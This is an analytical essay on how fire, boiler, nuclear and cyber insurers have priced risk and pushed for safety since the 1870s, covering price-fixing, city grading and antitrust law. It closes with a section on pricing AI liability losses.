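| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago, 1871 | $90–100 million | 68 | about 40% |
| Boston, 1872 | over $50 million | 32 more | about 70% |
| Baltimore, 1904 | $55 million | a few, all from Maryland | 90% |
| San Francisco, 1906 | $230–250 million | 20 suspended business, some only for a time | about 90% |

The table uses Baranoff's figures, which imply a range for San Francisco. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley 1916), a history endorsed by the insurers' own trade association, puts their loss in Baltimore at only about $30 million.

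A limit of $10,000 a block kept the loss from any ordinary fire small, but it did not cap the loss when a whole city burned. The San Francisco fire burned 520 blocks, so a company with $10,000 at stake on each would have owed $5.2 million. In 1907 the president of the insurers' association reported that this one fire had wiped out all the underwriting profit American fire insurers had made since 1860 and left them with a deficit of nearly $80 million on $4.3 billion of premiums. The calculation excludes investment income, so their shareholders had done better than it suggests.

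Policyholders fared much better after the fires of 1904 and 1906 than after those of the 1870s. Baranoff credits price-fixing agreements among insurers, which kept premiums high enough to build reserves for a bad year. These agreements probably explain much of the improvement, but some companies survived the San Francisco fire only because their shareholders put in more money. An Illinois commission quoted by Brearley found that the fire ruined three of the state's largest insurers, and that the stockholders of one of them restored its assets with their own money.

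### The National Board's first decade

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, which later paid for Underwriters Laboratories' buildings, began as an attempt to fix prices. Seventy-five companies founded it in July 1866, after the country's fire losses rose from $29 million to $43 million in a year. Their stated aims were to set uniform premiums and agents' commissions, act against arson and protect their common interests, with no mention of construction, water or fire engines.

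Competition had made it hard for insurers to charge more for dangerous buildings. One factory owner turned down quotes of 2.5 and 3 percent from agents who knew the building, wrote to an agency in a neighbouring town and got a policy for less than 2 percent by return mail. By 1869 the board had set rates for 1,824 places, but member companies secretly told their agents to undercut them, and the board gave up enforcing rates the next year. The Chicago fire revived the agreement on rates for about sixty days. After the Boston fire, the members raised prices by 30 percent in small towns and 50 percent in larger cities. About a hundred new companies then appeared and undercut them, and in 1877 the board stopped setting rates and voted to cut its yearly budget from $113,000 to $15,000.

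While the board was strong, its members collected about 90 percent of the country's fire premiums, and it used that power to press Chicago for reform. In 1874 its inspectors found that the city had gone back to building in wood, that politics influenced the fire department, and that the firemen never drilled. The board demanded a strict building law, more water and a reorganized fire department, and gave the city until October 1. When the city didn't comply, the member companies stopped doing business there, and some non-members followed. A citizens' association asked for a General Shaler to take charge of the fire department, and he went. By late November the city had made enough progress for the insurers to return.

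Insurers could also withdraw coverage to fight laws they disliked. In 1885 New Hampshire barred them from agreeing on rates and required them to pay the full face value of a policy after a total loss, even if the building had been worth less. Every out-of-state company left, and their agreement to stay away lasted four and a half years. Their objection to the second rule was reasonable, because the rule made it profitable to overinsure a building and burn it. But the people who decided to withdraw coverage from the state were unelected.

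### Why insurers put up with bad buildings

In 1873 the National Board's president, Henry Oakley, admitted that insurers had partly understood the danger of modern buildings but were afraid to refuse them, "preferring to go with the multitude". He was speaking soon after the Boston fire, which had spread along wooden mansard roofs on top of stone buildings. One company lost little in the fire because its general agent had once climbed to the roof of a solid-looking granite row, found a single undivided wooden attic running its whole length, and declined to insure it. Most agents had little reason to inspect buildings so carefully, since they earned a commission on each premium. A company that rejected too many of their customers might lose their business to a rival.

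Fires could even be good for the insurance trade as a whole. Suppose losses take 60 percent of premiums, expenses 35 percent and profit 5 percent. Insurers that pay $6 million for fires will then collect $10 million in premiums and keep $500,000. If losses double and insurers can double their prices, they keep $1 million. In an interview in *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes 2015), the sociologist Marc Schneiberg says that many insurance executives thought this way and did not mind high average losses as long as premiums kept pace. In 1880 an insurance journal objected to the idea that preventing fires was part of the business, arguing that if somebody averted the danger, "there is no occasion for the underwriter at all".

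This attitude became harder to sustain. According to Rhodes, price rises after Baltimore and San Francisco met fierce political resistance, and the factory mutuals were competing for the best industrial customers. London's insurers had faced similar pressures after the Tooley Street fire of 1861. They raised rates on riverside warehouses by up to 300 percent and refused to review them until the owners divided up their huge buildings. According to the Insurance Museum, the merchants protested, the two sides failed to agree, and the dispute led to the founding of a competitor, the Commercial Union.

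### A price for each defect

Schedule rating, which some local boards of agents were using by the 1880s, put a price on each feature of a building:

rate = base rate + charges for defects − credits for protection

The rate is the premium for each $100 of insurance. In F. C. Moore's Universal Mercantile Schedule of 1893, the base rate applied to a standard building in a standard city. A Chicago schedule for brick buildings, described in *Indemnity For Loss By Fire*, had a base rate that reflected the local water supply and fire protection, and added a charge for each storey above a standard height. Another schedule added 20 cents for every wooden partition between ground-floor shops. The shortest schedules had fewer than twenty items, while Moore's had thousands.

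Here is how a schedule might have worked for a store insured for $50,000. Apart from the partition charge, the figures are invented.

| Item | Cents per $100 |
| --- | --- |
| Base rate for the town | 100 |
| Extra height | +10 |
| Open lift shaft | +15 |
| One wooden partition | +20 |
| Dangerous building next door | +25 |
| Night watchman and extinguishers | −10 |
| Final rate | 160 |

The owner pays $800 a year. Enclosing the lift shaft would save $75 a year, so if the work costs $300, it pays for itself in four years. The neighbour's building adds $125, which the owner has no power to change.

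The charges had a weak statistical basis. McIntosh, writing for actuaries, observed that for generations insurers had divided fire rates much more finely than their loss records could support. Pedoe likewise found that individual judgment counted for more than mathematics. The charge for an open shaft might therefore have been half or twice what it should have been. But even a rough charge gave the owner a reason to fix a real danger, which a flat rate did not.

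Competition was a bigger problem. If a rival offered the same store a policy for $700 and did not ask about the shaft, the owner would take it and leave the shaft open. A schedule could influence owners only if most agents in a town agreed to apply it, and insurers gave this as one reason for fixing prices. Schedules also did little for ordinary householders. According to *Problems of Fire Insurance Rate Making*, insurers usually charged dwellings and small shops one rate for all properties of the same construction in an area with similar fire protection. The owner of a small house would not get a lower premium by removing a hazard, but would if the town got better hydrants.

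### From the insurers' rule book to city law

In the early 1890s, National Board members noticed that their best customers' buildings were burning unusually often, and they suspected the new electric wiring. A later report described how current from a trolley car got into the telephone wires and started fires in two places. In August 1892, the insurers' electrical inspectors held an emergency meeting at the board's offices and drew up common wiring rules. The National Electrical Code followed in 1897. By April 1901, the governments of 125 cities were enforcing the board's code.

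In those cities the rules applied to every owner, insured or not, as state boiler laws later did. The cities got a technical code without paying engineers to write it, and insurers benefited because no competitor could waive the rules.

It is hard to say how many fires the code prevented. An insurance journal counted 121 electrical fires in 1890 and 750 in 1900, but the National Board's electrical bureau listed 2,650 for a single year around 1900. Electricity was spreading quickly and investigators were getting better at recognizing electrical fires, so neither count shows how many there would have been without the code.

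Insurers also needed allies. The National Fire Protection Association, founded in 1896 largely on the National Board's initiative, wrote standards for sprinklers, extinguishers and fire doors, and now publishes the electrical code. Its 1905 membership list, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 38* (Schulte, 2011), includes national societies of architects, mechanical engineers and waterworks officials as well as the insurers' boards.

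Building codes met more resistance than wiring rules because they made construction more expensive. In the early 1890s insurers backed a model building law in New York, but legislators from Buffalo, Jamestown and smaller cities wanted exemptions and the bill died. Baltimore's fire made cities more receptive. In 1905 the National Board published a model building code for large cities, and later sent a revised version to the mayor and fire chief of every city with more than 5,000 people. A version for small towns came out in 1914 (Schulte 2011, *Fire Protection History-Part 44*). Many cities adopted the code whole or with changes. The federal government drew on the same expertise when the National Board's consulting engineer chaired the committee behind the Department of Commerce's *Recommended Practice for Arrangement of Building Codes* (1925).

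In the Baltimore fire, the frames of the city's "fire-proof" buildings survived, but most of their contents burned. The historian Sara Wermiel concluded, as Rhodes reports, that such buildings could help to stop a great fire, but not if they stood as "islands in a sea of firetraps". In *The Fireproof Building*, according to a reviewer, she argues that government contracts and building regulations gave architects and manufacturers the incentive to develop fireproof construction, which cost far more than ordinary construction. This fits Schneiberg's account that insurance rates in 1904 typically did not reward it. On this evidence, public law did more than premiums to bring about the safest buildings.

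### Giving a whole town a grade

A store owner could enclose a lift shaft, but insurers had to persuade the city government to build reservoirs and provide better water mains and fire engines. They had a strong argument in the price of everyone's insurance. As early as the 1870s, the National Board told its agents in Rochester, New York, to remove a 20 percent surcharge from every building that the city's new waterworks protected.

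After the Baltimore fire the board made such inspections systematic by appointing a Committee of Twenty, whose engineers had studied 55 large cities by May 1906 at a cost of $183,635. By 1916 the board had three travelling teams, each with a waterworks engineer, a mechanical engineer to inspect the fire department, a structural engineer and an assistant. Inspecting a city of 100,000 people took about four weeks. The teams tested hydrants in groups, because one hydrant might have plenty of pressure until firemen opened four others on the same main. They ran each fire engine at full speed and measured the stream. They also examined building laws and crowded business districts, and sent a report to insurers, city officials and the local press.

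In their most famous report, from October 1905, the engineers wrote that San Francisco had "violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up". The city burned six months later. Brearley treats this as proof of the engineers' foresight, and they were right about the wooden houses and the exposed business district. But an earthquake had started about fifty fires within three hours and broken the water mains, which no ordinary fire would have done. The report also counts against the insurers, who had a written warning from their own experts and still had well over $200 million at stake in the city when the fire came.

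Other cities spent money after their inspections, though accounts differ on how much. Brearley says 42 of them spent more than $37 million. Crawford and Goh say in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (2025) that 43 spent $5 million within eighteen months of the committee's first report, and that St. Louis acted on 55 percent of the committee's recommendations within a year. Growing cities would have bought some pumps and pipes anyway, so even the lower figure probably overstates what the inspections achieved.

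In December 1916 the board adopted the *Standard schedule for grading cities and towns of the United States*, which used such inspections to sort towns into ten classes, with class 1 the best. The board told mayors that it did not set premiums. Local rating organizations set them, starting from a base rate that depended partly on a town's fire protection.

Suppose the owners in a town carry $20 million of insurance, and a better grade lowers the base rate from $1.00 to 85 cents per $100. Together they save $30,000 a year, which would cover the cost of a $300,000 waterworks in ten years, even without counting the fires it prevents. The owner of the $50,000 store saves only $75 a year, which is too little to justify building a waterworks alone but may be enough to win the owner's support for a tax to fund one.

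Insurers did not always reward cities promptly for better fire protection. By late 1908 Louisville had almost finished about $600,000 of improvements to its water system, but its businesses were still paying surcharges that insurers had imposed after the Baltimore fire. The Louisville Board of Trade's *The Work of the Special Fire Insurance Committee* records that local insurers promised to remove the surcharges as soon as possible by applying a new schedule. Louisville, 500 miles from Baltimore, was therefore still helping to pay for Baltimore's fire four years later. Insurers had to recover such a loss from somebody, but the more they spread it over other cities, the less each city's premiums reflected its own risk.

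Grading also had to withstand pressure from local politicians who wanted better grades. Ted Tochterman, who inspected cities for the National Board in its last years, told FireRescue1 that the board kept to its schedule and stayed out of city politics. He knows the board's work well but is biased in its favor, since he admires it and collects the board's documents.

American cities stopped burning down in this way soon afterwards. The historian Peter Charles Hoffer, whom Rhodes quotes, calls the Baltimore fire the last in America to destroy a city centre from a single source. Insurers' inspections and codes probably helped, but cities paid for the water mains and enforced the codes. Professional fire departments cannot be the whole explanation, because most cities had them long before Baltimore burned. According to *The Development of Municipal Fire Departments in the United States* (1979),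 no American city paid its firemen in 1852, but most cities of over 10,000 people did by 1880, more than twenty years before the Baltimore fire. Builders were also replacing wood with steel and concrete, partly because of fire and partly because of cost and height.

Insurers had not made America as safe from fire as Europe. By the National Board's own comparison, fires in a normal year in the early twentieth century cost about $2 per person in America and 33 cents per person in six European countries. Cheap timber explains much of the gap, but insurers had not come close to closing it forty years after they first organized nationally.

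### Price-fixing and the antitrust laws

Ohio passed the first law to stop insurers from agreeing on prices in 1885, and 19 states had one by 1906. Insurers got around these laws by setting up private bureaus that issued "advisory" rates. A New York legislative inquiry, the Merritt Committee of 1910 and 1911, found that most fire insurers made only modest profits and that their cooperation was often in the public interest. New York let them keep setting rates together, but required them to charge the same for the same kind of property and to report their losses in a uniform way. Other states followed. Schneiberg describes this as a bargain in which legislators accepted joint rates in exchange for oversight, and owners and cities got lower prices if they reduced their hazards.

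In the early 1940s the federal government indicted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, whose members sold 90 percent of the fire insurance that stock companies wrote in six Southern states. Brook's *Public Interest and the Commissioners'-All Industry Laws* quotes the Supreme Court's summary of the charges. The members had allegedly fixed premiums and commissions, cut outside companies off from reinsurance, and threatened to boycott customers who bought from those companies. In five of the states, inspection and rating bureaus helped to police the arrangement. If the charges were true, the kind of organization that inspected buildings for defects also helped to stop competitors from insuring them for less.

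In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal antitrust laws applied to insurance across state lines. Insurers had relied since 1868 on a decision that insurance was not interstate commerce. The Court decided only that the indictment could stand, not whether the association had done what the government alleged. But the ruling put every joint rating bureau in the country at risk.

Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The act exempted insurers from the antitrust laws to the extent that states regulated them, but left boycotts, coercion and intimidation illegal (Dirlam and Stelzer, *The Insurance Industry*, 1958). Every state passed a rating law between 1945 and 1948. Insurers could again set rates through a bureau, now with the state's approval, and a company could apply to charge a different rate.

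Defenders of joint rates had a serious argument. An insurer doesn't know what a policy will cost until the claims arrive, and a single company has data on too few fires to calculate reliable rates. If a company cuts its price so far that it fails, its customers suffer, as Chicago's policyholders did when insurers failed after the 1871 fire. Brook, a Chicago insurance lawyer, was unconvinced. He pointed out that the companies that had fixed prices, not the public, had asked for the new laws, and he thought these companies wanted protection from competition.

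Later events suggest that insurers needed shared information more than identical prices. In Dirlam and Stelzer's survey from the late 1950s, thirteen state insurance commissioners reported that more companies were filing their own rates, and six saw no change. By the 1970s the bureaus' rates were officially only advisory, but insurers still used common loss records and inspections. Cities had long since written much of the insurers' safety advice into law, so an insurer that undercut its rivals could no longer undo all of it.

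### What survives

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a successor to the rating bureaus, still grades towns, though insurers no longer control it. ISO's sample *Loss Cost Quote Report* (2015) for a building in Charlotte, North Carolina, lists the building's construction and sprinklers, the town's fire protection class, and a separate grade for how well the local government enforces its building code. The North Carolina Rate Bureau's *Dwelling Policy Program Manual* (2013) generally put a house more than five road miles from a fire station in class 10, the worst.

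Insurers' standards can still become local law. After a 2018 wildfire destroyed more than 90 percent of Paradise, California, the town council wrote the recommendations of an insurers' research institute into a local ordinance, according to Crawford and Goh, including one to keep a five-foot strip around each house free of anything that burns. In January 2025 Mercury became the first major insurer to start selling new homeowners' policies there since the fire. By August it had issued fifty, in a town that had rebuilt about 2,600 homes.

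## The conditions under which insurers have reduced harm

Insurers worked on safety in boiler rooms, textile mills, electrical factories and whole cities, but some of this work went much better than the rest. The factory mutuals got sprinklers into their members' mills within twenty years, while the National Board of Fire Underwriters could not even stop its own members from undercutting one another. A comparison of the four cases suggests eight conditions that may have mattered:

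- Frequent, similar losses: an insurer with many comparable claims can work out what a risk costs on average.
- Bounded, independent losses: each loss has a ceiling and does not bring on others, so the insurer can survive its worst year.
- Visible causes: an inspector or a laboratory can find the defect before it does harm.
- A known remedy that costs less than the loss it prevents.
- Losses that fall on the buyer: the person who buys the policy and could take the precaution would otherwise pay for the damage, either directly or because a court orders it.
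- Purchase that is hard to avoid: an owner who dislikes the insurer's demands can't easily go without.
- An insurer that keeps the gain from prevention: no rival can take the customer as soon as the danger has fallen.
- Public law that reaches people who did not buy.

| Condition | Boilers | Mills | Electrical goods | City fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, similar losses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Small fires only |
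| Bounded, independent losses | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Visible causes | Mostly | Yes | In a laboratory | Yes |
| Known, cheaper remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Losses fall on the buyer | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Purchase hard to avoid | No | Partly | Yes, for the label | Partly |
| Insurer keeps the gain | Until 1883 | Yes | Shared | While price agreements held |
| Law reaches non-buyers | From 1907 | No | By 1901 | After 1905 |

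Some of these marks are debatable. Boilers get only "partly" in the first row because very few of the boilers the Hartford company insured exploded in any one year. A mill owner could leave a mutual at any time, but would lose a large yearly refund. Nobody had to insure a house before wiring it, but an inspector might reject a contractor's work if it used unlabelled wire.

No condition held fully in all four cases. The two that came closest were a cause that somebody could see or test for and a remedy that cost less than the damage. But insurers took some action on safety in all four cases, so the table can't show whether they would have failed without these conditions. Testing that would require cases where insurers achieved little, and scholars disagree about how common those are.

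### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the most confident case for insurers. In the Cato Institute version of their article, they argue that a government agency can often inspect only a small sample of the conduct it regulates, and that it does not pay its staff by results. A court considers only the disputes people bring to it and the evidence the two sides present. An insurer has records of all its customers' claims and a financial motive to learn from them.

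Insurers may also pay for precautions that benefit other people. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, deters thieves in general because they can't tell which cars have one. The driver who buys it gains nothing from protecting the neighbours' cars, but an insurer that covers many of those cars benefits. American insurers often give owners who install it 20 percent off their premiums.

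A change in the law forced owners of fuel storage tanks to give up cover from government clean-up funds and buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks. Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* reports that accidents then fell by more than 20 percent. In Michigan alone, the change prevented an estimated 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs, or about $133,000 a leak.

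Sceptics think insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance creates. The worry dates back to at least 1865, when, according to the law professor Kenneth Abraham, a New York judge blamed "increasing accidents" on a rule that let railways contract out of their duty of care to passengers. In 2022 Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also a law professor, gave the argument its fullest modern form. In the earlier example of a group of factories, insurance made owners careless and raised the number of fires from 100 to 110. Abraham and Schwarcz would expect insurers' efforts to bring the number back toward 100, but seldom much below.

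Skeptics argue that a deductible is just a part of the loss that nobody has insured, so insurers deserve no credit for the care it produces. Trout answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. Skeptics also point out that an insurer that makes its customers safer may lose them to a competitor. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that customers may resent safety advice and that giving it may expose the insurer to lawsuits. Trout also cites research finding that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers that cover discrimination claims mainly coach employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

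The fuel tank study is good evidence that insurers who price by risk do better than a government fund that doesn't. It doesn't refute the sceptics, because the owners had cover both before and after the change, so it can't show whether insurance made the tanks safer than they would have been without it. Suppose there would have been 100 leaks without insurance, and the fund made owners careless enough to raise that to 130. A 20 percent fall would still leave 104 leaks, more than there would have been without insurance.

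The evidence on workers' compensation has a similar problem. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that once American law clearly made employers liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers' engineers worked to prevent injuries, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But the new liability also gave uninsured employers a reason to put guards on machines, and factories changed in many other ways over that period. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that workplaces, especially large ones, became safer when insurers based each firm's premium on its own claims. This again compares one way of pricing insurance with another, rather than insurance with no insurance.

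Trout takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that they have mostly been collecting examples, and he includes his own earlier work in the criticism. In his view, insurers have the most room to improve matters with rare disasters that harm strangers. For ordinary product accidents they have less, because customers already put pressure on manufacturers. How much insurers then achieve depends, in his account, on four things:

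- The policyholder: a large company may get audits and engineers, while a household gets a standard policy, because visiting every house would cost more than it saved.
- The risk: insurers do badly with harms that appear decades later, such as asbestos disease, because the claims come too late to affect the premium of whoever caused them.
- The insurer: mutuals and specialists tend to prevent more losses than general insurers. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can do this well.
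- The market: an insurer with few competitors keeps more of what it saves.

Trout notes an exception to his point about markets. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company by the usual practice in its industry. If one insurer covered the whole industry, a new safety method adopted by one customer could make all the others look negligent. The insurer might therefore help the least safe companies catch up but discourage the safest from improving further. To reduce this danger, Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

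This account fits the historical cases better than either simpler position. But Trout does not try to measure how much each factor matters, so one could use the factors to explain almost any result afterwards. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit if governments relied more on insurers. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not pay for it.

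### Nuclear power: inspection without a loss record

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance, and insurers had no history of reactor accidents from which to calculate a price. Congress addressed both problems in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the system that grew out of the act, a plant's operator is liable for an accident up to a fixed limit and must carry insurance, and the government covers losses that the insurers can't. Insurers pooled their money in a joint company, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the compulsory liability insurance.

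The company employs nuclear engineers, who regularly inspect the plants and report their findings and recommendations to the operators. They also give each plant a score called the Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Fire insurers had similarly charged a shopkeeper extra for an open lift shaft.

Most insurers price a risk by counting past losses and assuming the future will resemble them. Nuclear insurers instead had to work out how an accident might happen, which Trout calls causal risk-modelling. Suppose a reactor's main pump fails once in 100 years of operation, the backup pump fails one time in 50, and the operators make the wrong response one time in four. If these failures are independent, all three will happen together once in 20,000 years. But if whatever stops the main pump, such as a flood, always stops the backup too, the accident will happen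 once in 400 years. The calculation doesn't need a record of past accidents, but it depends heavily on whether the engineers have noticed that one event could stop both pumps.

I chose those figures to match two real estimates.

A study published in 1981 inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. With a hundred reactors running, those rates imply an accident every four years and every 200 years, respectively. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

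The comparison may make the insurers look better than they were. The 1981 study came out two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, whereas the government report dated from 1975. Trout believes, however, that insurers were already pricing accurately in the 1970s. A loss frequency calculated from premiums can also be too high. If an insurer charges $500,000 a year for $200 million of cover, the premium implies a total loss once in 400 years. But if $400,000 of that premium pays for inspection, expenses and a margin for uncertainty, the insurer expects a total loss only once in 2,000 years.

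There is better evidence that the engineers could judge individual plants. Their scores correlate with the reports of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The engineers may have partly copied the Commission's reports, which the insurers could read, but copying is a harder way to explain the correlation with the private index.

Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers a good deal of the credit. Their share is hard to measure because the Commission regulated the same plants, as did the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect its own members. A second insurer, the mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the institute. In one case, a utility's two top executives ignored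 the institute's warnings, and the institute got them dismissed by sending those warnings to the company's board and to the Commission.

The insurers have never had to bear the cost of the worst possible accident. They now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence, but after inflation their maximum cover has hardly risen since 1957.

Causal modelling also works only for dangers that insurers have thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

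### Cyber insurance: many claims and little prevention

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to disclose thefts of personal information. People who learned that their data had been stolen began to sue, and companies wanted insurance to cover the cost. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them, as fire insurers had done for sprinklers.

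The market grew, but the discounts mostly did not follow. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) find that cyber insurers help companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability but do little to improve their security. Most insurers assess customers with a long questionnaire. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. It can also say that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. Insurers learn so little from the answers that most set premiums by the company's revenue and industry.

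An insurer can make money by charging every company the same premium, without making any of them safer. If 1,000 companies each have a 2 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim, an insurer that charges each of them $30,000 a year will collect $30 million and expect to pay out $20 million. If one company spends $5,000 a year to halve its risk, the insurer saves an expected $10,000, but the company's premium stays at $30,000. The company has no reason to spend the money unless its uninsured losses would be large enough to justify it.

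*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) explains why years of claims did not solve the problem. Companies kept many cyberattacks secret, so insurers started with little information. Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge of claims for ransomware, programs that lock files until the victim pays, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Closer inspections might have helped, but brokers and customers disliked them, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose business to competitors.

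Even the claims files often failed to record which safeguards a company had in place when it was attacked. Insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes prefer to omit these details because a victim's lawyer could use them in court. They are cautious because of the money at stake. In a 2015 Ponemon Institute survey of breached companies, the average company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. The insurer could therefore save money by keeping the evidence out of court, even if this made the next attack harder to prevent.

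Cyber insurers also risk claims from many customers at once, as fire insurers did when a great fire burned through a city. Companies all over the world depend on Windows and a few cloud providers, so one fault could affect a large part of an insurer's customers. Insurers have responded by limiting their cover, excluding attacks by foreign governments, and asking for a government backstop.

Trout replies that the market has improved. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have come to agree on certain requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with helping to make that safeguard standard. Scanning is a serious answer to the complaint about questionnaires, because the insurer can check for itself whether a customer's systems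 are open to attack. Insurers' role in spreading multi-factor authentication is less certain, because companies had their own reasons to adopt it. A proper test would compare similar companies with and without insurance.

Trout also points to the insurers' profits. Two malicious programs spread around the world in 2017. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, but cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. He blames the heavier losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when many employees suddenly began working from home, but that can't explain the ransomware claims of 2019. A low loss ratio also shows only that insurers charged enough for what they covered. Trout accepts that it shows little about how well they priced individual customers, and that exclusions and low limits helped to keep it down.

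Finally, Trout argues that even a crude premium can reduce harm. If the price rises with a company's size, the company pays more as it does more of whatever creates the risk. This is sound in theory, but by Trout's figures a typical cyber premium is 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy limit. For $10 million of cover, that comes to $5,000 to $50,000 a year, which would hardly slow a growing business.

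On this evidence, Schwarcz and Wolff are right about most of the market's history. Their conclusion may become less true if continuous scanning spreads and insurers base their prices on it.

### Which conditions look necessary

The table applies the same eight conditions to the two later cases.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, similar losses | No | Frequent, but changing |
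| Bounded, independent losses | Mostly, through law and policy limits | Bounded by policy limits, not independent |
| Visible causes | Mostly | Poorly, until scanning |
| Known, cheaper remedy | Mostly | Partly |
| Losses fall on the buyer | Yes, by law | Partly |
| Purchase hard to avoid | Yes, by law | Mostly no |
| Insurer keeps the gain | Yes, through a monopoly | Rarely |
| Law reaches non-buyers | Yes | Mainly through disclosure rules |

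Nuclear and cyber insurance differ in almost every row of the table, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. But they show that insurers don't need frequent losses to inspect and price a risk, and may not do so even when losses are frequent.

An insurer seems to need a way to tell safe customers from dangerous ones. Inspectors could do this for most boilers, mills and reactors, and a laboratory could do it for wire. Insurance gave little protection against dangers that inspectors couldn't detect, such as cracks hidden in lap joints, however often they visited. A workable remedy is also necessary, because finding a danger is of little use if nobody can afford to remove it.

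The harm must also cost the insurer money. Fire insurers ignored asbestos disease because they did not pay for it. The law can change this by making the customer liable, as it did for nuclear operators. The potential loss must be large enough to justify paying for an inspector. Some British boiler insurers didn't inspect when the policy covered only £100, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. The loss must also be small enough for the insurer to survive. Insurers exclude losses that could ruin them, or fail when the losses occur, as many did after the Chicago fire. A legal cap or a government backstop can keep the insurer's loss within that range.

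Someone has to pay for prevention, but it doesn't have to be an insurer with a monopoly. Mill owners paid through their mutual insurers. Hartford's customers kept paying for boiler inspections after the company had a dozen competitors, because an explosion would have cost them more than their policies covered. Cyber insurers' customers did not fund prevention in either of these ways, and they often resisted closer inspection.

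Boiler and mill owners did not have to be required to buy insurance, because they wanted to protect their own property. A requirement becomes much more important when the likely victims are strangers and the company could not pay the damages it owed. Trout cites research on environmental damage, including a study of drilling companies, in which requiring insurance improved results. Without public law, insurers could make their own customers safer but could do little for everyone else, and in some of the historical cases most people were not customers.

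Frequent losses mainly help insurers set an average price. They can also reveal a cause if someone records what happened, as when broken lanterns stood out in the mutuals' list of fires. But they are a poor guide to whether a particular customer is careful, and to rare disasters. A small number of large fires accounted for most of the money the Boston mutual paid out.

Frequent small claims may discourage an insurer from examining a risk closely. According to Trout, insurers entering a new market often sell policies with low limits and wait to learn about the risk from the claims. In the pollution research he cites, insurance for small, frequent releases sometimes increased harm, while insurance for rare, large ones tended to reduce it.

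Insurers with few past claims to learn from have to examine the risk itself. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how insurers that cover uncertain tax bills hire leading tax lawyers to study each transaction before they agree to a policy. Hartford's inspectors had an easier task because they could learn from defects as well as from the few explosions. They found about two thousand dangerous defects for every explosion among the boilers the company insured.

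## Whether insurers can price and pool AI losses

An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline later had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims. An insurer pricing AI liability has to start from known losses like these, and the second is more than two million times the first.

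*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this range to one kind of failure, in which an AI system confidently produces false content. But its four examples look more like four different risks.

| Company | Amount | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada | CAD 812 | A chatbot promised a refund that did not exist |
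| Arup, an engineering firm | $25 million | Criminals imitated its executives with a deepfake, a realistic AI-made fake |
| Google | $110 million claimed | AI search summaries allegedly defamed a business |
| Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Authors sued over copyright |

The four cases average about $409 million, but that figure would not help an insurer price any of them. Arup's loss was a fraud, and a crime policy might have covered it whatever tools the criminals used. The Google figure is only the amount the other side demanded. An insurer would have to sort AI losses by cause, as Marten did with boiler explosions, before an average could be useful for pricing.

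### Counting lawsuits and incidents

The number of cases is growing. CSIS cites an estimate by Wolfe Research that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140 percent, which implies about 330 the year before. Testudo Global, which sells AI insurance, found that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. But the count starts when few people used such systems, and a cumulative total can't fall. The Stanford AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2024.

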